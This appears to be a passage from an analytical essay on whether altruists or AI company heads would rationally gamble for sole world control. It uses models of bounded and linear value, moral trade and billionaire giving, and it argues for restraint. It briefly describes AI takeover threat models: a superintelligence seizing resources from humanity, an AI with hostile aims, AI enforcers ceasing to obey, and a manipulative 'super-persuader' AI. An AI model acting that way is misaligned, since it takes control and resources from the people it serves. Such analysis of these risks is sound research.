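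If value has an upper limit, sufficiently large prizes stop adding much and the game has only a finite worth. But limits also have problems, as Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024). Suppose a person can repeatedly swap one gamble for another with 99.9% of the chance of winning and ten times the prize. Each swap looks like an improvement, but after 10,000 of them the chance of winning is below one in 20,000, and further swaps make it as small as anyone likes. Making every swap is reckless, because it means giving up a sure good for a tiny chance of something enormous, while stopping is timid, because it means refusing a vastly larger prize to avoid a tiny extra risk. The remaining option is to deny that a series of improvements must lead to something better. An upper limit on value makes people timid, which may be the least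 bad of the three when the gamble is a bid for world power.

*Beyond Existential Risk* supports a ceiling with the example of a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives, on Earth or beyond it if they choose, with a great variety of cultures and very little suffering. It suggests that nobody's ordinary moral judgement would favour trading this for a 0.1% chance of an even better future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. Anyone who accepts a ceiling for this reason should put it low by cosmic standards, since the utopia needs only one star.

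The essay describes a version of total utilitarianism that adds up everyone's wellbeing and then applies a function with an upper bound, such as the hyperbolic tangent. If one common-sense utopia reaches half the bound, four reach 98% of it and ten reach 99.997%. An altruist with this view could accept one millionth of MacAskill and Moorhouse's 10^22 stars, or 10^16 stars, and lose practically nothing.

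MacAskill and Moorhouse nevertheless find such low ceilings implausible. If the limit applies to the whole universe, and the universe contains countless alien civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so the view becomes linear in practice. If the limit instead applies to the difference humanity makes, one option could be worse than another even though it gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of value.

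Another difficulty is how to count suffering. Suppose a view sets separate limits on how much good and bad things can count, and treats the two alike. If one star system full of good lives gets halfway to the upper limit, one full of terrible lives gets halfway to the lower limit. A civilisation spread across 10^22 stars would then achieve at most half its potential if a single star system were terrible. A person with this view could create enough happiness with a tiny share of the stars, but might still want power over everyone else to prevent suffering anywhere, like the campaigner who cannot accept a ban covering only 99% of the world.

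If a view instead subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit, a future with some suffering can still count as very good. But so would a future with a million galaxies of misery, enough happy galaxies to balance them exactly, and one common-sense utopia. MacAskill and Moorhouse find that strange, because one extra star should not turn a future no better than extinction into a near-perfect one.

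MacAskill sets out a more recent theory, which he is developing with Christian Tarsney, in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026). As he explains in *The Saturation View: Some Responses*, the value of a life depends partly on how many similar lives exist, and adding near-duplicates has less and less value. Under total utilitarianism, the ideal future could consist of one blissful experience repeated across endless galaxies. The saturation view favours variety, which other people's projects may supply better than a single ruler would. But the theory has its own serious problem, because it implies that one more victim makes the world hardly any worse if very many people have already suffered in much the same way.

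Many people will be unsure whether value has a ceiling, and how they handle that uncertainty can decide the matter. Suppose someone thinks a bounded view and a linear view are equally likely to be right. On the bounded view, a share of one millionth achieves everything, and on the linear view it achieves one millionth. If K is how much more is at stake on the linear view, the share is worth

(1 + Ks) / (1 + K)

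as a fraction of sole control. That is about a half if both views have equal stakes, but only about 0.001 if the linear view has 1,000 times as much at stake.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the method that gives every view equal stakes in the best future. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under that method, this discovery would have reduced the linear view's influence on ordinary decisions by the same factor, which seems absurd. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the more plausible methods give the linear view more weight, but they do not consider the question settled. A small doubt about whether value has a ceiling could then be enough to restore the case for seizing control.

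### Trade between different values

An altruist with linear values may get most of what they want by bargaining with people who want something else. Forethought describes a bargain in which people with common-sense values turn the Milky Way into their utopia, while total utilitarians use all the other galaxies. If there are 20 billion galaxies in reach, the first group gives up distant resources it has little use for, and the second group gives up only one galaxy in 20 billion. If a failed takeover would leave the utilitarians with nothing, they should attempt one instead of accepting this bargain only if their chance of failing were below one in 20 billion.

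Both sides gain because they value different things, and this can happen even when one side is a small minority. The philosopher Toby Ord calls such exchanges moral trade. In a smaller example, someone who hates littering agrees to recycle if someone who cares about recycling agrees to stop littering. Mistrust and the difficulty of negotiating prevent many such deals today. MacAskill and Moorhouse think superintelligent AI could make unbreakable contracts and search for deals that human negotiators would never find.

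Trade seems much less promising between groups whose values are both linear. Each group wants to use every galaxy for its own purpose, so neither has distant resources to spare. Similar values can even make a bargain harder. Two people who each want a different god worshipped may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

If one group values only bliss and another only wisdom, some resources could serve both groups by supporting beings who are both blissful and wise. But if each group has very precise ideas about the best use of resources, a mixture of their goals may satisfy neither. Without such mixtures, a thousand equally powerful linear groups would each get a thousandth of the galaxies. A group that saw no value in what the others did would then attempt a takeover if its chance of success were better than one in a thousand, even if failure would leave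 it with nothing.

Altruists' share would depend on how many rivals have linear goals, some of which could be selfish, such as owning as many galaxies as possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse very roughly guess that altruists would be about ten times as common among people with linear goals as among people in general. If one person in 1,000 were an altruist of the right kind, such altruists would make up about 1% of those competing for the distant galaxies. A bargain would multiply their influence by ten, but most of the galaxies would still go to others.

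Bargaining also allows threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her what she wants. Suppose people end up using 1% of all resources to carry out threats. This lowers the value of the future by at most two percentage points if bad things matter as much as good ones, but if they matter 100 times as much, the bad outweighs all the good.

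Fear of such threats could give an altruist a reason to want sole control, since no rival could then threaten them. A dependable ban on threats would remove that reason without a takeover, although MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that everyone could agree on what counts as a threat. They also list concentrated power among the main obstacles to a great future. When only a few people have power, it is less likely that any of them holds the best values, and trade among them cannot help values that none of them holds.

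### A ruler with the wrong values

If few futures come close to the best that anyone could achieve, the altruist's own rule probably wouldn't either, so they should not value it at 1, as assumed so far. Let r be the value they should expect from it instead. Sole control, even with guaranteed success, would be better than a very small share only if r were greater than v. MacAskill estimates that a surviving future would achieve 5–10% of its potential. On that estimate, a person who had a 3% chance of finding the right values, and would otherwise create nothing worthwhile, should refuse sole control even if it were offered without risk.

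On a linear view, taking sole control isn't justified even if everyone else is just as likely to be wrong. If each person has a 1% chance of being right, sole control gives a 1% chance of a perfect future, while dividing the resources among many people puts about 1% of the resources to their best use. These options have the same expected value, so there is no gain to justify the harm and risk of a takeover.

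MacAskill gives one argument on the other side. Suppose the value of the future is the product of five factors, such as how well people treat digital minds and divide up space, and each factor has a random score between 0 and 1. If different people settle each matter independently, the expected product is 1/32. If one decision-maker gets the same score on all five, it is 1/6, more than five times as much, although the average score on each factor is the same. In this model, a chance that one person gets everything right is better than near certainty that different people will get some things right and others wrong.

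MacAskill finds the argument intriguing but warns against acting on it without more research, because centralised power has a terrible record. The model also leaves out the fact that when many people hold power, they can learn from one another's mistakes, and those with better ideas can persuade the others or trade with them. A sole ruler who used AI to enforce the rules, and who perhaps would never die of old age, could make a mistake permanent.

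Some commenters on drafts of MacAskill and Moorhouse's work believed that even a dictator would eventually work out what is good and pursue it. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this very implausible. The dictator might learn the truth and not care, or might avoid learning it for fear that it would change what they want. And if the commenters are right that careful thought leads everyone to the same values, other people would reach those values too, so an altruist would have little reason to take their place.

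Altruists may also misjudge themselves. MacAskill lists several ways a person who seeks power for good purposes could misuse it. They might give in to temptation or lose touch with honest critics, or power might change what they care about. They might also have deceived themselves from the beginning, since sincerely believing in one's own noble purpose helps people gain power. The altruist can try to choose another ruler instead, but they could be wrong about that person too.

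A would-be ruler's claim that only central control can keep humanity safe would not by itself justify that control, even if it were true. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical strong world government that reduces the risk of extinction from biological weapons this century from 1% to zero, but makes all later civilisation 5% worse by restricting freedom and diversity. If a free and perfectly safe world has a value of 1, the expected value is 0.95 with the government and 0.99 without it. Extinction risk would have to exceed 5% before this government was worth having, and a government under one unaccountable person could easily make civilisation more than 5% worse.

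### Moral limits on seizing power

A person can believe that more good lives are always better and still think it wrong to seize power over everyone. MacAskill points out that a theory of which outcomes are best does not by itself determine which actions are permissible. Someone could accept a linear view of value and also a rule against gambling recklessly with other people's lives. He also says his arguments about improving the future do not imply that every means of doing so is acceptable.

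The limit has to be firm, however. An altruist who treats the wrongness of a takeover as one drawback among others would weigh it against as many as 10^35 lives. Many philosophers who believe in moral prohibitions make an exception when breaking one would prevent a great enough disaster. For a total utilitarian who counts the lives that distant galaxies could support, the stakes exceed almost any such threshold.

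One response is to make the prohibition absolute. Another is to distrust the calculation. A person who concludes that they ought to overthrow every government has probably made a mistake, because many people in history have reached similar conclusions and most of them did great harm. MacAskill similarly keeps to common sense when abstract arguments recommend something that seems plainly wrong or harmful.

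MacAskill adds two reasons for cooperating that do not depend on a prohibition. The first is that people usually achieve more when they pursue aims that others share, partly because it is hard to tell well-meaning power-seekers from selfish ones. The second is that if people chose rules before knowing who would be powerful, nearly everyone would prefer rules that increase the total available to all over rules that let one person take a larger share of it. He thinks people should often act as if they were making that choice.

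He does not regard these reasons as decisive. Abolitionists and campaigners for women's suffrage had to build influence for decades before they could change the law. But their success depended on convincing other people, and someone with sole control would not need to convince anyone.

### MacAskill and Moorhouse's answer

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject, for most people, the argument that an altruist has a duty to gain as much power as possible if a great future is a narrow target and nobody else is aiming at it. They compare worlds that differ in how far people would come to agree about ethics after careful thought under good conditions.

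In the first kind of world, beings with different starting preferences almost never agree. In the second, humans agree with one another but not with aliens or AIs. The two authors think this second world is less likely than many people do, because shared human preferences are too vague to pick out one precise ideal. In the third, a fairly large proportion of humans, aliens and AIs would reach the same view, perhaps because the arguments for it are better or because having good experiences shows that they are valuable.

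Seeking power makes the most sense if there is almost no agreement. Suppose an altruist in that world begins with a billionth of all power, and the future is on course to be one hundred-millionth as good as it would be under their sole control. That is more than their share of power because they may be able to trade or influence important decisions. If a lifetime of successful power-seeking makes them a hundred times as powerful, the future becomes one millionth as good as it could be, so the gain is about one millionth of the best possible value.

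Now suppose that broad agreement is possible, that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and that a surviving future would achieve 10% of its potential. Raising the chance of survival by one part in 100,000 adds 0.00001 × 0.1, also one millionth of the best possible value. Raising the quality of a surviving future by slightly more than one millionth of its potential adds the same amount. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a person who devotes their life to either aim can probably do better. An altruist who is unsure which world they live in should therefore concentrate on the one where agreement is possible. In that world, the best actions do not involve seeking personal power.

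Another reason is more debatable. If there is no broad agreement to be found, MacAskill expects that after reflection he would care less about distant galaxies and hold something closer to ordinary moral views. He therefore thinks less is at stake for him in that case, even though that is when seeking power would accomplish the most.

Their comparison works for somebody who starts with a billionth of the world's power, but they concede in a footnote that it fails for anyone who is already extremely powerful. Suppose the head of an AI company has a 10% chance of taking sole control. If nobody else would ever share the executive's values, the attempt is worth about a tenth of the best possible value. To match that in a world where agreement is possible, the executive would have to raise the quality of a surviving future from 10% to 22.5% of its potential. Removing every threat to human survival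 would not be enough, because it would add only 2% of the best possible value.

An executive with that much influence might greatly improve the future by peaceful means, for example by ensuring that no company or government can dominate the others. Whether peaceful means are better than a takeover depends on how likely agreement is and how much damage a takeover would do. The numbers that should reassure an ordinary altruist are therefore inconclusive for the few people who could attempt a takeover. In their case, the argument for restraint has to rely much more on moral limits and the danger of error.

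### How common these views are

Few people seem to hold a fully linear view, although many accept part of it. *Population Ethical Intuitions* (Caviola et al., 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. On average, participants thought it good to create new happy people and bad to create new unhappy ones. They preferred populations with more total wellbeing, as a total utilitarian would, but they also preferred populations with higher average wellbeing. Some thought it better to add suffering people to a miserable world if that raised the average. Encouraging participants to reflect strengthened their preference for the higher total.

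These answers do not show that people would keep wanting more galaxies of happy lives. A person can approve of adding happy people to a small population and still think a trillionth planet of them would add hardly any value. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that most people do not find it intuitive that a society would be better simply for being larger.

Surveys of philosophers provide only indirect evidence of how many hold linear views about value. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 31% of respondents accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an action depends only on its consequences. Total utilitarianism is one form of consequentialism, but many consequentialists reject the total view. Some philosophers who are not consequentialists also think that more good lives make the world better, so the proportion who hold linear views could be higher or lower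 than 31%.

Forethought says that values on a cosmic scale are very unusual at present and that altruists are unusually likely to hold them. Both could change. Great wealth may leave people with little else to spend money on, and superintelligent advisers may lead more of them to linear views, including views unrelated to other people's welfare.

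## People with both kinds of goal

Few people care about only one thing. A total utilitarian who hopes to fill galaxies with happy people also wants their own children to be safe, and an executive who mostly wants comfort may also want a place in history. For most people who might seek sole control, how much it is worth to them therefore depends on how their satiable and insatiable goals combine.

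### Adding an insatiable goal to a satiable one

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss AI systems with both kinds of goal in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, they point out that a diver whose equipment fails will fight for air, but people who have enough oxygen don't keep stockpiling it. The desire for oxygen is satiable, but the desire to improve the world may not be, because someone who kept finding cheap and enjoyable ways to improve it would probably keep using them. A person with both desires always has a use for more resources, so their preferences as a whole are insatiable. Similarly, an AI with many goals would always want more if even one of those goals had no limit.

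This correctly describes what the agent wants. It implies that the agent will take extra resources when doing so has no downside, but not that it will risk what it already has to get them. Whether it takes that risk depends on how much the extra resources would add and how much it could lose. A diver who wants to improve the world would gladly accept a million dollars to spend on it, but wouldn't give up their last tank of air for the money.

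Yudkowsky and Soares need only the conclusion about cases where an agent can take more without giving anything up, because they have in mind a superintelligence that could take what it wanted from humanity at little risk. They compare it to people who destroy chimpanzee habitat for land and timber. Those people don't have to give up any of their own territory to get more. An executive considering a takeover usually has something to lose, unless the executive's AI is so powerful that success is almost certain.

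*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another page of the supplement, considers whether people who say they have no great ambitions might still wish for an end to malaria if they found a friendly genie who granted wishes without hidden side effects. Many would, but this wish requires no sacrifice and harms nobody, so it shows that they prefer a better world without showing whether they would gamble for one. The example is more useful as a warning that some people leave the world alone today mainly because changing it is hard work, which AI could do for them.

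Yudkowsky and Soares call their reasoning about sums of preferences a simplification. Their underlying claim is that a mind has a simpler and more stable structure if it keeps pushing towards a goal than if it pushes a little and then stops. That is a prediction about very capable AI systems, and it gives no reason to think contented people are rare.

They also argue that an agent with a limited goal might want unlimited resources to make sure it achieves the goal, or to defend the result forever. An AI that only wanted to paint one car red could keep using energy to check the colour and guard the car. For a person with a comfortable share, however, gambling for sole control is a poor way to gain certainty. If they would lose the share by failing, the attempt makes their comfort safer only if it is more likely to succeed than the share is to last.

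### A fixed weight for each goal

One way to model mixed preferences is to score each goal from 0 to 1, as a fraction of the most that anybody could achieve. The insatiable goal has a weight of w and the satiable goal has the remaining 1 − w. A guaranteed share of s fully meets the satiable goal and achieves a fraction s of the insatiable one, so its utility is (1 − w) + ws. Sole control has a utility of 1. If failure has a utility of zero, the break-even probability is

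p* = 1 − w(1 − s).

An executive who cares nine times as much about a comfortable life as about spreading a favourite philosophy has a w of 0.1. With a share of one millionth, their p* is about 0.9, so they should turn down an 80% chance of ruling the world. Their preferences are still insatiable, because a larger share would always spread the philosophy further.

This restraint depends on failure reducing the executive's comfort. If a failed attempt left the executive with half the value of a comfortable life, p* would fall to 0.82. It would be 0.47 if the attempt left nine tenths, and one in a million if it left all of it. In that last case the executive is comfortable whatever happens, so only the philosophy affects the decision, even though it has a tenth of the weight.

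A similar problem could arise with AI systems. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving AIs the things they want that take little to provide, but warns that an AI that also has hostile aims could then concentrate on those aims.

The slight scruples that would stop a purely satiable person from seizing power are not enough to stop someone who also has an insatiable goal. For the executive with a w of 0.1, a guaranteed victory adds almost 0.1 to utility. The executive would decline it only if seizing power felt at least a ninth as bad as losing a comfortable life.

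### A fixed value for each dollar

The fixed-weight model measures success against the most that anybody could achieve. A person might instead value each additional dollar's worth of a goal equally, however large the economy is. Suppose comfort is worth 1 to someone with an income of at least $100 million a year and 0 to anyone with less, and each dollar of income adds another 10^−15 through an insatiable goal. The insatiable goal would be worth as much as comfort only at an income of $1,000 trillion a year, so its contribution would be too small to notice at any income people have today.

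Suppose the share is one millionth and failure is worth almost nothing. If the economy produces $100 trillion a year, about a quarter more than world output in 2017 at market exchange rates, the share is $100 million, which is just enough for comfort. Sole control is worth 1.1, so the break-even probability p* is about 0.91. If the economy produces $100,000 trillion a year, the share is $100 billion and is worth 1.0001, but sole control is worth 101, so p* falls to about 0.01. The person's preferences are the same in both economies, but the insatiable goal could add a tenth of the value of comfort in the smaller economy and 100 times its value in the larger one.

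Growth encourages restraint at first. In an economy of $10 trillion a year, the share would be only $10 million, and this person would gamble at almost any odds to reach the $100 million threshold. Once growth has lifted the share to the threshold, they have something to protect and become very cautious. Further growth gradually removes that caution. Real people have no such sharp threshold, so the change would be smoother, but it would still be a problem for the argument that abundance makes sole control pointless, because enough abundance can eventually make sole control worth a gamble.

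The two models give the same results for any single economy if w has the right value. They differ in whether the insatiable goal's weight should grow with the economy. In the fixed-value model, it rises from about 0.09 when output is $100 trillion to 0.99 when output is $100,000 trillion.

### Which model fits people better

If someone learns that the future economy will be 1,000 times larger than they thought, and that their share will grow in proportion, the fixed-weight model implies that they would still risk the same amount for sole control. This requires each dollar's worth of the insatiable goal to become 1,000 times less valuable to them.

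That is reasonable for a person who wants to govern as much of the world as possible, or convert as much of it as possible to a creed. Such a person cares about proportions, and the proportion a dollar can buy shrinks as the world gets richer. It is a strange attitude for an altruist, because curing a sick child does the child just as much good in a large economy as in a small one. The fixed-value model is therefore better for altruists who add up the good in all lives, and for anyone who wants to own as much as possible.

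Many people probably fall between these types. Once comfortable, they would always like more influence or more money for good causes, but each addition matters less than the one before. For example, comfort might be worth 1 to such a person, and every tenfold rise in income above $100 million might add another 0.1. The next table compares this person with the other two, assuming in each case that the share is one millionth of the economy and that failure is worth almost nothing.

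| Yearly output | Share | p* with a fixed weight of 0.1 | p* with a fixed value per dollar | p* if each tenfold rise adds 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 trillion | $100 million | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| $1,000 trillion | $1 billion | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| $10,000 trillion | $10 billion | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| $100,000 trillion | $100 billion | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.68 |
| $1,000,000 trillion | $1 trillion | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.70 |

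Growth makes the person in the last column slightly more cautious, because the value of the share keeps rising while the extra value of sole control stays at 0.6, for six more tenfold steps. Growth makes someone less cautious only when the value of extra resources to the insatiable goal diminishes very slowly or not at all. How common such goals are is partly an empirical question, and the habits of very rich people offer some clues.

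### How wealth changes what people spend on

People tend to spend each dollar where it does most for them. Comforts lose their appeal quickly as a person buys more of them, so a growing fortune should go increasingly towards whichever preference diminishes most slowly. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, writing for Forethought, represent this with the utility function

U(x, y) = f(x) + y,

where x is spending on oneself, y is spending on others, and f rises more and more slowly. Someone with this utility buys things for themselves until another dollar of comfort is worth no more than another dollar given away, and then gives away the rest. If they reach that point at $1 million a year, they give away 90% of an income of $10 million and 99.999% of an income of $100 billion.

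Someone with even a weak desire to do good could in this way end up spending almost all of a very large fortune on it. But the same could happen with any other goal whose returns diminish slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that someone might want to collect galaxies like stamps, or keep building shrines to themselves, knowing that the shrines benefit nobody. They expect altruism to receive a larger share of all resources than it does now, but don't think the argument gives strong grounds for expecting it to receive most of them.

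We also can't tell much about what a person would risk from how they divide their spending. In the fixed-value model, someone with a share of $100 billion a year would spend $100 million on comfort and the other $99.9 billion on the insatiable goal, but that goal provides only about 0.01% of their utility. They would hardly mind losing the $99.9 billion but would try very hard to keep the $100 million that pays for comfort. Another person with the same spending habits might care so little for comfort that they would risk everything for a much smaller chance of success than the first person would need.

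Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, doubts that wealth will make people much more altruistic. He predicts that if AIs reliably do what people ask, people will use them mostly to increase consumption for themselves, their families and their friends. In 2019 the median American household put only about 3% of its spending into gifts and charity, although it was many times richer than its ancestors. Barnett also observes that people usually act on their selfish wishes when these conflict with their altruistic ones. For example, most people keep eating meat even if they dislike the suffering it causes. He expects future people to settle space for a return on their investment rather than from a sense of duty to fill it with happy lives.

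One critic replied that selfish desires should be fairly easy to satisfy once everybody is much richer, so moral goals would take up most resources in the very long run. Barnett thinks it is unclear whether selfish desires have a limit. His evidence is about who benefits from people's spending and doesn't show whether they would ever have enough. An executive who spends everything on their family could be content with a guaranteed share, or could always want more for the family. If Barnett is right, fewer people would seize control in order to fill distant galaxies with happy strangers, but the argument for restraint would still depend on how much people want for themselves.

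### How much billionaires give away

MacAskill and Moorhouse look at how much billionaires give away to check whether great wealth makes people more altruistic. They put billionaires' combined wealth at about $16 trillion and assume a real return of 5%, which gives a yearly income of $800 billion. They estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. They treat this as weak evidence that even enormous increases in wealth would not greatly raise the proportion people spend on others.

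The assumed income is a rough estimate. Forbes (2026) puts billionaires' wealth at $20.1 trillion, while a census by the research firm Altrata puts it at $15.1 trillion, according to Fortune (2026). At a 5% return, billionaires would be giving away 5.0% of their income on the higher figure and 6.6% on the lower. The assumed return affects the result more. Forbes's total rose by $4 trillion in a year, partly because new people joined the list, and the $50 billion given away is little more than 1% of that increase.

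The estimate of giving has a more serious weakness. It starts from the roughly $190 billion that people with more than $30 million gave in 2022. Billionaires own about a quarter of that group's wealth, so MacAskill and Moorhouse attribute about a quarter of the gifts to them. This assumes that billionaires give the same proportion of their wealth as the rest of the group. The estimate therefore can't show whether people give a larger proportion as they get richer, which the argument about wealth and altruism predicts.

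Tax records provide a better test for the United States. Balkir, Saez and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?*, matched the 400 richest Americans on Forbes's list to their tax returns. They counted a person's share of company profits as income even if the company kept the money. On this measure, the top 400 gave 11.4% of their income to charity in 2018–20, compared with 1.5% for the population as a whole. They also gave a larger proportion of their wealth, 0.6% a year against 0.3%. The richest 100 or so of the 400 gave 12.8% of their income, and the rest gave 9.2%.

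This is evidence that the proportion people give rises with wealth, although MacAskill and Moorhouse suspected that it might fall within rich countries. Altruism may not explain the whole difference, since large donors also get tax deductions and public recognition. Fortune's 2026 review of leading donors points out that many of the biggest gifts go to the donor's own foundation, which by law has to pay out only 5% of its assets each year. A billionaire can claim the tax deduction for a gift and still influence how the foundation uses the money for decades.

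Yearly figures leave out other gifts. Americans left $62 billion to charity in their wills in 2025, about a tenth of all American giving, according to Fortune's 2026 report on bequests. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *2024's Top Donors* (2025) adds that some billionaires give very large sums irregularly, while others give anonymously. Lifetime totals include irregular gifts but can still miss anonymous ones. Graphic Online's *Here is why America's Richest Billionnaires are getting richer, according to Forbes* reports that the 400 richest Americans had given away $319 billion over their lives, or about 4.6% of what they would have had if they had given nothing. Their combined wealth rose by $1.2 trillion in a single year, almost four times their lifetime giving.

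Averages also hide large differences between people. MacKenzie Scott, who received a large fortune in her divorce from Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, has given away 46% of her net worth, according to a Forbes estimate cited in Fortune's 2026 profile of her. Someone deciding whether to trust an executive with powerful AI would learn more from that executive's own record than from the 6% average. Even a generous record would not show whether the executive would take a large risk to have more to give.

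Billionaires keep most of their money, so low giving doesn't show that they spend the rest on luxuries either. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that gifts make up perhaps 20–50% of what billionaires spend rather than save. Balkir and colleagues ignored the consumption of the very richest in one calculation because it was so small compared with the growth of their fortunes.

### Why rich people keep so much

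Carroll (2000), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, examined this behaviour using American surveys from 1983 to 1995. People who save only for their own future consumption should start running down their wealth in old age, but the richest 1% showed no noticeable tendency to do so. Providing for heirs doesn't seem to explain this. Only 2% of the richest households named leaving an inheritance as their most important reason for saving, and 4% put it among their top five. Rich elderly people without children almost never said they usually spent more than their income.

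Carroll concluded that the richest people either want wealth for its own sake or get something from holding it, such as power or status. His model adds a value for wealth to the value of consumption:

U = c^(1−ρ) / (1 − ρ) + (w + γ)^(1−α) / (1 − α).

Here c is lifetime consumption and w is the wealth a person keeps (not the weight in the earlier model). ρ and α determine how quickly extra consumption and extra wealth, respectively, lose value, and γ allows people with little money to spend it all. If α is smaller than ρ, richer people keep a larger share of their money. For instance, if ρ is 2 and α is 1, a person who becomes rich enough to keep 100 times as much wealth consumes only about ten times as much.

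Someone with those values can get only so much benefit from consumption but always benefits from more wealth. They resemble the person in the last column of the table, who always wants more but doesn't value it in proportion to its size. Carroll's evidence can't establish the value of α for billionaires, and a founder might keep company shares mainly to stay in charge. But the evidence suggests that even people with every comfort often have a further goal, which sole control could serve.

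A person with these preferences should become more willing to take risks as they get richer, because more of the value they get from extra wealth comes from goals with slowly diminishing returns. Investment data fit this prediction. Wachter and Yogo (2010) found that a model with basic and luxury goods could explain why richer American households put a larger proportion of their wealth into stocks. *Wealth Fluctuations and Risk Preferences* (2023) estimates that a lasting 10% rise in income reduces a person's risk aversion by 1.7% on average.

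If risk aversion kept falling at that rate while income rose 1,000-fold, someone who began with an η of 2 would end with an η of about 0.6, where utility has no ceiling. Nobody has data for such a large change, and the decline could stop well before then. Still, the possible decline is a reason to be cautious about applying an η estimated from ordinary incomes to a person with $100 billion a year.

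Rich people may also hold risky investments for reasons other than their preferences. In *Portfolios of the Rich* (2000), Carroll considers the difficulty business owners have raising money from others. They may have to put their own fortunes into their companies, and they accept the risk because the expected returns are high. He thinks both preferences and this difficulty are important. People who enjoy risk may also be more likely to become very rich, in which case an executive's boldness could have come before the fortune.

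## How reliable the guaranteed share would be

The calculations so far have included the risk of attempting sole control but not the risk of accepting the guaranteed share. A person who accepts the share would depend on governments, courts and rivals to keep a promise for decades while AI changed the balance of power among them.

### Adding reliability to the calculation

Suppose the share arrives with probability q, and the person otherwise ends up with F, the same income that a failed attempt would leave. Accepting the share then has an expected utility of q × u(sW) + (1 − q) × u(F), and the break-even probability becomes

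p* = q × [u(sW) − u(F)] / [u(W) − u(F)].

This is q times the original p*. For a fully satiable person the original p* is close to 1, so the new one is about q. Such a person doesn't care about owning everything, so they should choose whichever route is more likely to give them enough. If the share is 90% reliable, they should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 90%, but if the share is 50% reliable, the chance only has to be above 50%.

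The next table uses the earlier example, with an economy of $100,000 trillion a year, a share of $100 billion and $10,000 a year after failure. The last column is for a share that is certain but half as large.

| Shape of utility | p* if the share is certain | 90% reliable | 50% reliable | Certain, but halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.000001 | 0.0000009 | 0.0000005 | 0.0000005 |
| Logarithmic | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
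| Bounded (η = 2) | 0.9999999 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.9999998 |

For a very rich person with η at 2, losing half the share for certain barely changes p*, while a 50% chance of losing all of it halves p*. Even ten halvings, which would leave about $98 million a year, would lower p* only to 0.9999. High taxes are therefore a much smaller threat to a very rich person's restraint than total confiscation. Partial losses matter more for people with small shares, since cutting a $40,000 share to $20,000 lowers p* from 0.75 to 0.50, also with η at 2.

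Sole control may not last either. Allies could betray the new ruler, or the AI systems that enforce the ruler's orders could stop obeying. If control lasts with probability h, and a fallen ruler ends up with F, then p* must be divided by h. With h at 0.8 and a share that is 90% reliable, p* is above 1 for a satiable person, so they should refuse even an attempt that is sure to succeed at first. If the share is only 50% reliable, p* is 0.63. Bostrom and colleagues point out that automated security and surveillance could help a regime survive without elite or public support. This would raise h and make an attempt more attractive.

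If a danger, such as AI systems that nobody can control, is equally likely to ruin the person under either option, it lowers q and h in the same proportion and p* does not change. Fear of such a disaster is a reason to seize control only for someone who thinks they could prevent it by ruling.

Small yearly risks matter to someone who expects to live for a very long time. Suppose a person who no longer ages values every secure year equally. A share with a 1% chance of loss each year lasts about 100 years on average, and sole control with a 0.1% chance of loss lasts about 1,000. If losing either leaves nothing of value, p* is only 0.1. If the two risks were reversed, the person should refuse sole control even if they were certain to get it.

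Fear of a rival can also lead satiable people to attempt a takeover, even if they don't want to rule anyone. Suppose two company heads would both be content with a share, but whichever moves first has a 70% chance of taking control and ruining the other. If one thinks the rival will move with probability t, their chance of keeping a share by waiting is only 1 − 0.7t. Once t exceeds 43%, that chance falls below 70%, and moving first becomes the safer way to secure a comfortable life.

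### What could make the share firm or weak

Most people now live on income from work. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) cites economic research in which, once machines can do every task, wages fall to the cost of the computing needed to replace human workers. Any further income would have to come from property or the government.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay, argues that humanity as a whole need not become poor. People would still own companies and other assets, and AI could invest for them. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. But the essay predicts that ownership will be very concentrated, so most people's shares would depend on political decisions.

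A state that no longer needs its citizens' work has less reason to make those decisions in their favour. Mohseni cites evidence that governments tend to be less accountable to citizens when they rely little on taxing them. The essay accepts that this could concentrate power in a small group of owners, executives and officials, but doubts that these people would lose their own positions as long as AI did what they wanted. Its author guesses that a future in which all people lose power even though AI is well aligned is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

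Company heads have more to fear from voters. If few people have large incomes, everyone else has a reason to tax those who do. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reports that 69% of Americans surveyed would support making AI companies hand half of their stock to a public fund. A satiable founder could easily live with losing half. The greater worry is that a government that had taken half could use the same power to take the rest.

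Anyone whose power is growing may later try to renegotiate their promises. A company that agrees today to share its profits may be able to ignore the agreement once its AI is stronger than the courts. The other side knows this, and may prefer to act while it still can. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that a law accepted by all parties could protect people who live on income from what they own. Mohseni replies that someone has to enforce the law. If AI systems enforce it, those systems, or the people who control them, will decide how safe the share is.

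Requiring the owner's signature may not protect a share much either. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", an AI that could argue almost anyone into almost any deal. A person could then sign away a legally sound share, apparently of their own free will. An adviser with equally strong AI might prevent this, but people with small shares would need access to one too.

### What the mutualism paper proves

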